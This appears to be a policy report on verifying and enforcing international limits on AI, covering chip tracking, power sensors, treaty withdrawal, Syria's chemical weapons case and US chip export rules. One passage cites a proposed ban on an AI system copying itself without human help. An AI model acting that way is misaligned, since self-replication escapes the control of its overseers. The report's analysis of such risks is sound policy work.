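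Inspections don't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors found gaps in its declaration for years afterwards. But the inspections gave other members something specific to dispute with Syria, whereas suspicions about a biological weapons programme depend mostly on intelligence and defectors.

### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspection

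A government could in principle prove its compliance by letting its rivals inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other vulnerable.

In their model, one state can secretly try to arm, at a cost of k and with a probability λ of success. Success is worth W to it, compared with what it would get if the other side caught and punished it. The other state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one soon becomes obvious. The agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and S is the most that the first state can receive from those savings. It loses S once the other side discovers the cheating. If the discount on future payoffs is ignored, the state complies when

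[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

This is a more detailed version of pL ≥ G. The expression in brackets is the chance of discovery, S is the loss, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. For example, if λ = 0.1, W = 70 and k = 2, the net gain is 5. With S = 20, the chance of discovery must again be 0.25, which requires τ to be about 0.17.

If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough to deter it, the arming state need not admit inspectors. Otherwise it must, and the inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak or which officials might join a coup. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating without making the arming state too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

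Coe and Vaynman support this with three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons each could monitor by itself.

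Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the failure of many arms talks. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement mainly because the other side will not accept enough monitoring to satisfy them. That seems plausible for the Cold War, though it leaves open why similar rivals sometimes agree and sometimes do not. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that changes of leader or social unrest create uncertainty that can make agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception tend to choose intensive monitoring.

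Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. Iraq's case suggests false alarms matter, since other governments took its refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Treating refusal as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can, makes it harder to hide a weapons programme but also puts pressure on a state that is only protecting other secrets.

### When a technology is hard to inspect

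Two properties of a dual-use technology affect how much inspection threatens a state's secrets. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors can learn about things the agreement does not cover.

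| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships between the world wars: limits that spies could check |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks, no agreement |

Missile limits became easier to verify once Soviet military missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964, the Soviet space programme still used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. The United States wanted to inspect both before agreeing to a missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. They also had other reasons to agree by then,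 including a rough balance in their nuclear forces.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside. But nuclear plants are usually isolated, and a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Arms control for satellites became harder as they took on more roles. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By the 1980s, an inspector who examined a satellite might also have learned about communications, navigation and surveillance.

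Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and modern space systems are all widely used, and their military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Of these, only biotechnology has a major arms control treaty, and that treaty has no inspections.

AI as a whole has the same two problems. The same chips can run a shopping site, design a drug or plan an air strike, and an inspector who could see everything on them would learn about all of those uses. But a narrow ban can be limited to very large training runs, which are much easier to distinguish because few activities require thousands of advanced chips for months.

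### Ways to check AI chips and data centres

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which has not been formally peer reviewed, divides verification into four checks. A verifier must confirm that developers produced their declared models the way they say they did and that these models have the properties the rules require. It must also confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large collection of chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes most fine-tuning.

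Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover many of the same methods.

| Method | What it observes | Readiness | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Where chips are and who holds them | Physical counts possible now, given access | What the chips compute |
| Data-centre inspection | Buildings, chips and cabling | Possible now, given access | Undeclared sites, or which program is running |
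| On-chip records | The work each chip performed | Unsolved security problems | Activity on older or compromised chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Designs, with parts still to build | Work that stays within one chip |
| Power sensors | Electricity use over time | Laboratory tests | The purpose of a calculation |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know and will tell | Possible now | Secrets kept by a small, loyal group |
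| National intelligence | Communications, satellite images, human sources | In use for other weapons | Proof that other states can check |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and then use cameras to check that they stay where their owners say they are. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

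A verifier who knows where the chips are still needs to check how they are used. "Compute accounting" is meant to show that a data centre has too little unexplained chip time for a prohibited training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain. That is too few for a prohibited run that needs 5 million, but 20 similar data centres would together have 6 million chip-hours unaccounted for. Developers are getting better at spreading training across sites, so the calculation has to cover small sites as well as large ones.

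The verifier would check the declared work by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. This requires a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's models and data, which nobody has yet built. It also requires tests to detect falsely described data and code designed to pass the comparison.

On-chip records could provide the most precise evidence, according to Baker and colleagues. Many chips already have some of the security features needed. However, a government that relied on the records would have to trust the company that made the chip and every supplier that could have altered it. It might also have to replace chips that are too insecure to keep reliable records.

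Outside devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them before installation. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of a secure processor attached to each AI chip could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. They also favour limiting how fast data can move in and out of groups of chips. Such a limit would partly prevent violations as well as detect them. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

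The work published in 2026 is still at an early stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the available mechanisms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that would capture a chip cluster's traffic for later checking. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from data. It does not reveal the data, but it no longer matches if someone alters them.

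*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, while it trained models, answered queries and did unrelated work. The test is useful because it included an attempt at deception, in which training was hidden inside work the operator had declared as answering queries. But testing one instrumented chip is very different from monitoring thousands of chips controlled by a government that has years to practise deception.

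Even an accurate sensor could raise many false alarms. Suppose it detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant data centres. If 2 of 200 data centres are breaking the rule, the sensor will flag about 2 violators and 10 compliant ones. Each alarm might lead to a more intrusive inspection, which operators with secrets to protect want to avoid.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes requiring owners to turn off their chips if current methods cannot provide enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices would continually check that the chips stay off, which is much easier than verifying what a running chip is doing. But the rule would penalise lawful users whenever the available methods were too weak, and would make the ban much less narrow in practice.

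Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology and can reveal violations that no sensor could detect, such as an order to falsify a test. But their value depends on how many people know about a violation and whether those people can speak safely. Baker and colleagues therefore include ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. It is hard to see how an outside body could guarantee that protection inside a police state.

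### Whether several imperfect methods are enough

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip records, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 10% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 47% chance. But one government may control the staff, the buildings and the maintenance of the sensors, so a determined effort to hide a violation could defeat several layers at once, which would make the combined chance lower.

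Both papers are optimistic, with conditions. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they review need years of development, but that physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that rivals will refuse this access, especially if the data centre also does military work.

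Detecting violations therefore depends heavily on whether engineers can build checks that do not also enable spying. A trusted execution environment, a protected area on a chip, could let one country test another's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test. Existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also still unreliable, and running them securely would not fix that.

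Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, particularly if a monitoring device can also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but it could also let a violator's allies delay a response.

### Which AI activities are easiest to observe

The methods above suggest a rough ranking, from most to least observable:

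| Target | Type | What others can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Large concentrations of chips | Input | Construction, electricity use, heat and chip shipments, partly without permission |
| A service offered to the public | Use | What the service does to its customers and other people |
| Training compute at known sites | Input | Chip-hours, network traffic and power, if the operator cooperates |
| A model's dangerous capability | Capability | Test results, if the developer provides the real model |
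| Training data | Input | Files and records that are easy to copy or leave out |
| A military system choosing its own targets | Use | Often nothing that distinguishes it from a system under human control |

Inputs can be as hard to observe as capabilities or uses. A data centre is large and fixed in place, but a file of viral sequences can be stored on a pocket-sized drive. A banned service may be exposed by complaints from the customers it needs. A drone that needs its operator's approval before firing can look identical to one that does not, because the difference may be a line of software.

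The ranking could also change if algorithms improve or training is spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart list both among the core difficulties for verification. If developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips, a dangerous project will not need a large concentration of them, and inspectors will have to monitor many more places to have the same chance of finding it.

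## Penalties, withdrawal and the measured effect of bans

A violator loses nothing by being detected unless other states respond. In the condition pL ≥ G, monitoring raises p, the chance of detection, while L depends on what the other states are prepared to do. They might offer help, impose a penalty or go to war. A state can avoid some of these responses by leaving the treaty before it does what the treaty forbids.

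### What can follow a violation

Help makes sense when a government wants to comply but can't. In 1995, Russia and several of its neighbours admitted they would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The other members arranged foreign funding to close the factories, asked for regular reports in return and limited Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000.

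Members can also take away a violator's rights under the treaty, such as its vote at meetings. The Montreal Protocol's members can suspend a violator's right to trade in the controlled chemicals, which would treat it much like the non-members that the trade restrictions were meant to persuade to join. Fines require an authority above the violator. The European Union can fine companies, but states seldom accept such an authority over themselves.

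Sanctions and force lie mostly outside the treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Governments can still impose their own sanctions. Force has the worst consequences if the accusation is wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

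### Syria and the chemical weapons treaty

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of a US military strike. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* cites one count of at least 1,144 deaths and another of up to 1,466. The United States prepared to strike the government of Bashar al-Assad, then agreed with Russia that Syria should give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined within weeks, and by the following summer it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction.

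That was a large effect, and the threat of force probably explains most of it. But the declaration was incomplete. Assad's government listed 26 locations, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) now has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The attacks also continued. The United States assesses that Syria used chemical weapons at least 50 times after joining, according to a statement carried by HSToday. Some of these attacks used chlorine, which is dual-use.

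Other states tried most of the available penalties against Syria. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in February 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase that April, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France a year later. In November 2017, Russia also blocked the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded in 2018 by authorizing the OPCW to identify attackers itself.

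The OPCW's investigators reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in Ltamenah in March 2017. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare its remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records that Syria did none of these things. In April 2021, the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office.

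Syria's suspension was the first of its kind since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). It came four years after the attacks it punished. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it got 85%. If abstentions had counted, it would have failed with 64%.

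Syria could still attend meetings and remained bound by all its obligations. Losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for survival, and Assad still had not met the conditions when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. It is hard to tell whether the suspension deterred further attacks, because the fighting had already died down by 2021.

The new government opened sites and records to inspectors. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria amended its declaration. The council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, although the 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still open at the end of June. The council could restore the rights anyway because the members had decided in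 November 2025 to let it take "any progress made" into account. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this decision sets no precedent.

The change rewarded a government that was cooperating and might have needed years to find everything its predecessor had hidden. It also lets a future violator hope to negotiate its way back before it has fully complied, whatever the members say about precedent.

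In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. In early November they found more equipment probably connected with the chemical weapons programme. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia still disputes the findings against Assad's government. Over a decade of penalties and inspections had not made Assad disclose these weapons, but a change of government led to their disclosure within about 18 months.

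### How a state leaves a treaty

Assad never withdrew from the convention. Withdrawing would have revealed his intentions and might have brought back the threat of force, while remaining a member did him little harm. A government that expects to use a banned weapon openly has more reason to leave.

Most treaties let a state withdraw. A withdrawal clause makes joining less risky, since a state can leave if its situation changes, and a notice period gives the other members time to prepare. Where a treaty has no such clause, the general law of treaties usually requires all the parties to consent to a withdrawal, with narrow exceptions such as a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

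| Treaty | Notice | Conditions | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | 6 months | Must explain its reasons; cannot leave during a war it is fighting | Five, 2025–2026 |
| Cluster munitions | 6 months | Same as for mines | Lithuania, 2025 |
| Chemical weapons | 90 days | "Extraordinary events" | None |
| Biological weapons | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" | None |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" | North Korea, 2003, disputed |
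| Nuclear weapons prohibition | 12 months | "Extraordinary events"; cannot leave during a war it is fighting | None |
| US–Soviet limits on missile defence | 6 months | "Extraordinary events" | United States, 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Only after four years | None |

The "extraordinary events" must concern the subject of the treaty and threaten the withdrawing state's supreme interests, but that state decides whether they do. North Korea cited American hostility and a resolution by the international nuclear inspectors, and many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal. The United States said the missile-defence treaty stopped it from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue" states.

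The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, ended for all five members if any one of them withdrew. Withdrawal required two years' notice and could not take effect before 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Such a rule gives each member a strong reason to keep the others satisfied, but it also lets the least satisfied member end the ban.

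### The departures from the mine and cluster munitions bans

On 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It argued that it needed every available means of defence and that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine. Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland had never joined the treaty, so Lithuania had accepted a limit that its closest allies in the region had not.

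Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all joined the mine ban. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland followed in April. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their reason as the "security situation in our region".

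Russia had never belonged to either treaty, so its absence alone cannot explain why the withdrawing states left when they did. Finland and Poland joined the mine ban in 2012 knowing that Russia was outside it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the withdrawing states think an attack was more likely, and so they saw more military value in mines. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban. It had helped lead the campaign for the ban, and its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

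Governments that left the treaty have concrete plans to acquire mines. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined and now plans to replace them, which suggests that the treaty had constrained it rather than merely confirmed what it already wanted to do.

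Ukraine is also a member, but it could not leave in the same way, because its withdrawal would take effect only after its war with Russia ended. In July 2025, it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not allow. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, says Ukraine has since used and produced anti-personnel mines, including some made on 3D printers and dropped from drones.

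The wartime clause is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it. It did not stop Ukraine, and it gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as the five states that left did. The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, including Lebanon, which joined during its own conflict.

### Planning the end of an AI agreement

All these clauses concern a state that wants to leave while the danger persists. A broad limit on AI would also need a way to end once the danger had passed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke, surveys earlier treaties and finds none that sets conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved.

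Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the training compute of any one model. He pessimistically assumes that some states outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, though they would start far behind, and that no member can remotely switch off another's chips. A member that broke the cap would then mainly lose its reputation.

He asks which conditions should allow the cap to rise, and grades each for accuracy (whether it tracks the real danger), verifiability (whether members can tell that someone has met it), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves members) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully). He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

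| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the cap is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the final year preparing to train much larger models. Progress in preparedness is closest to what matters, but experts disagree on how much would be enough. If lifting the cap depends on a lack of incidents, anyone who wants to keep it could deliberately cause one. These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. As Finke says, a lack of incidents with today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

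Finke would postpone the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The ozone negotiations are a partial precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research, and the binding limits came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for raising them until later.

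A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke imagines an outside state acquiring enough chips to train a model at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took around four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Only about 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a notice period that short.

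The weak point is the fifth year, because if every member must accept the new conditions, a member that wants the cap to lapse can reject all of them and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on being in it. The short notice period is also a drawback, because a member with its own data centres could prepare a large training run during those four months and start it as soon as it was free to.

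Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up, and he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty bound its members for 14 years, although some of them violated it, at least in spirit. But it ended as soon as Japan was allowed to end it. Its history supports a long minimum term more than having no withdrawal clause.

Narrow bans avoid some of this difficulty. Finke thinks a rule against a specific capability, such as an AI system copying itself without human help, might not need a planned end because it would forbid the danger itself, whereas a compute cap restricts only a proxy for the danger.

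### Why good compliance may show little

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states might comply with treaties because most treaties require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements even though the penalties are weak. Those scholars concluded that violations come mainly from unclear rules or a lack of means to comply, and that helping states works better than punishing them.

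A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a larger penalty. Suppose the probability p that a violation is punished is 0.5, and states will never impose a loss greater than 6. The treaty can then deter violations worth up to 3. States that know this will write rules that nobody can gain more than 3 by breaking, and everyone will comply. An observer who saw full compliance and weak penalties might conclude that penalties hardly matter, even though the weak penalties had limited what the treaty could require.

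Comparing a ban's members with non-members can also mislead. Suppose that 70 of 100 states have no use for a weapon and join a ban on it, while 10 of the other 30 go on using it. No member uses the weapon and a third of non-members do, so the ban looks very successful even though no state has changed its behaviour. This is the selection problem, in which the states that join differ from the others in ways that would affect their behaviour even without the ban.

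Researchers can partly correct for selection by comparing each state's conduct before and after it joins a treaty, or by comparing members with outsiders that faced similar threats and costs. Neither method is certain to work. A state may join because it has just decided to change its policy, in which case even an immediate change would have happened without the treaty.

Syria joined to avoid an attack and gave up weapons it had recently used, so it is not a case of this kind and provides little evidence of what a treaty does without a threat of attack.

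### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues combined existing measurements of treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman describes in an article for Democracy Without Borders how his team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effect in numbers. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

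Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not, and nearly all the bans in this report belong to those fields. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that some environmental and human rights treaties may have done harm, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, under which child labour likely rose.

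Hoffman and colleagues also compared features of treaty design. Enforcement was the only feature within the drafters' control that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes.

The average is hard to apply to any one ban. A treaty that lowers tariffs and a treaty against torture have different aims, and no common scale measures how difficult each is to achieve. Hoffman and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting the fields separately. They had planned this division in their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, along with divisions by type of enforcement and quality of study. But even a single field such as security can include both a ban on one weapon and a limit on the size of armies.

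The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem. States decide whether a treaty will have penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Trade agreements are also easier to enforce, because a country can respond to a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, while no government can usefully respond to torture by another state in kind. Adding penalties to a human rights treaty might therefore achieve less than the comparison suggests, and might keep some states from joining. The protocol's examples of enforcement range from fines to "naming and shaming", so the result does not show which penalty to use.

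Almost every state has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with members. A rise in child labour after states joined could have had many causes other than joining.

A different error, ignoring a ban's influence on non-members, could make bans look less effective than they are. Suppose each state would have produced 10 mines without a ban. Under the ban, each member produces none and each non-member, influenced by the stigma, produces 6. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 6 mines per member, when the true effect is 10, and misses the reduction of 4 mines by each non-member.

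### Mines and cluster munitions inside and outside the treaties

Data on mines and cluster munitions show signs of this kind of influence. CSIS reported around 2018 that members of the mine ban had destroyed more than 53 million mines, while other states might still hold 50 million. Of the more than 50 countries that had once produced mines, 41 had stopped. Members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 97% of their stockpiles, and 18 of 34 producing countries had stopped. However, 47 states with stockpiles had not signed the treaty.

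Some production also ended in countries that had not joined the treaty. Argentina stopped making cluster munitions, and Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped in 2016. Textron said that the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The stigma around the weapons may have contributed to that climate, but so did reports of civilians killed by Textron's bombs in Yemen. The company was also losing orders.

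Trade in mines had declined before the mine ban treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before other governments adopted the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. The campaign that led to the treaty may have influenced the decision as well. US restraint did not last for either mines or cluster munitions. The United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines, even though Ukraine belonged to the mine ban.

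The use of mines has followed a similar course. CSIS found that only two governments, Myanmar and North Korea, had laid mines in the year before it wrote. The Landmine Monitor for 2026 adds Russia, Iran and Ukraine, and possibly the United States. The claim about the United States rests on images from Iran in March 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) says they show anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows its members to use.

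Casualties are a poor measure of whether members comply with the mine ban. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020. That figure includes casualties from other explosives left over from wars, and half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the ban. Many of the victims in Syria were people returning to land where mines already lay. Clearing such land is a more direct benefit of the treaty, which requires members to do it. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams made 163 square kilometres safe and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

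The evidence that the bans influence states outside them is strongest for the years when those states felt secure. The United States set limits on mines in 2014, later dropped them, restored them in 2022 and reversed them again in 2025. Because it was outside the treaty, it only had to change its own policy each time, whereas Finland and Poland had to give six months' notice to withdraw and explain their reasons to the other members.

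## Banning or withholding an AI input: chips, computing power and biological data

The United States changed its rules on exporting AI chips several times between January 2025 and November 2026. It could do this without other states' agreement because an export control binds only the seller. By contrast, one draft treaty would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and some biologists want to keep the most dangerous pathogen data away from model developers.

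### How the United States defines a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

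Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) puts the threshold for the strictest controls at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a seller could replace one large chip with several small ones.

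BIS added that test after sellers had designed chips to avoid an earlier rule. That rule, issued in October 2022, covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia kept its processing power, cut its connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. Nvidia also made a similar version of the H100, the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

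In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it good for running models to answer users' queries. As developers came to rely more on computing power used after training, the TPP limit became a poorer measure of a chip's usefulness to them.

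The blinding-laser ban defines the controlled item by its purpose, but that approach would not help much with dual-use chips. BIS can instead base its controls on who will use the chips, and its rules have moved in that direction.

### From chip sales to rented computing power

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term trend since 2022 as one of tighter controls, with interruptions. The interruptions were large:

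| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing and controls some model weights |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers |
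| January 2026 | BIS reviews H200 applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting to Chinese companies abroad and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have set the limit to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had previously designed chips to comply with earlier limits.

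A seller had to certify that exports would not delay orders from American customers. It could ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records according to which BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent alone had permission to buy 150,000.

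Few of these chips had arrived by the summer. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible. China was restricting imports to encourage its companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. Divided among the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that is $4,000 each, but an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Either Nvidia did not count most of those chips as sales in that quarter or one of the figures is wrong.

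On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips after the US tightened its controls on China. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends no chip or software to the customer.

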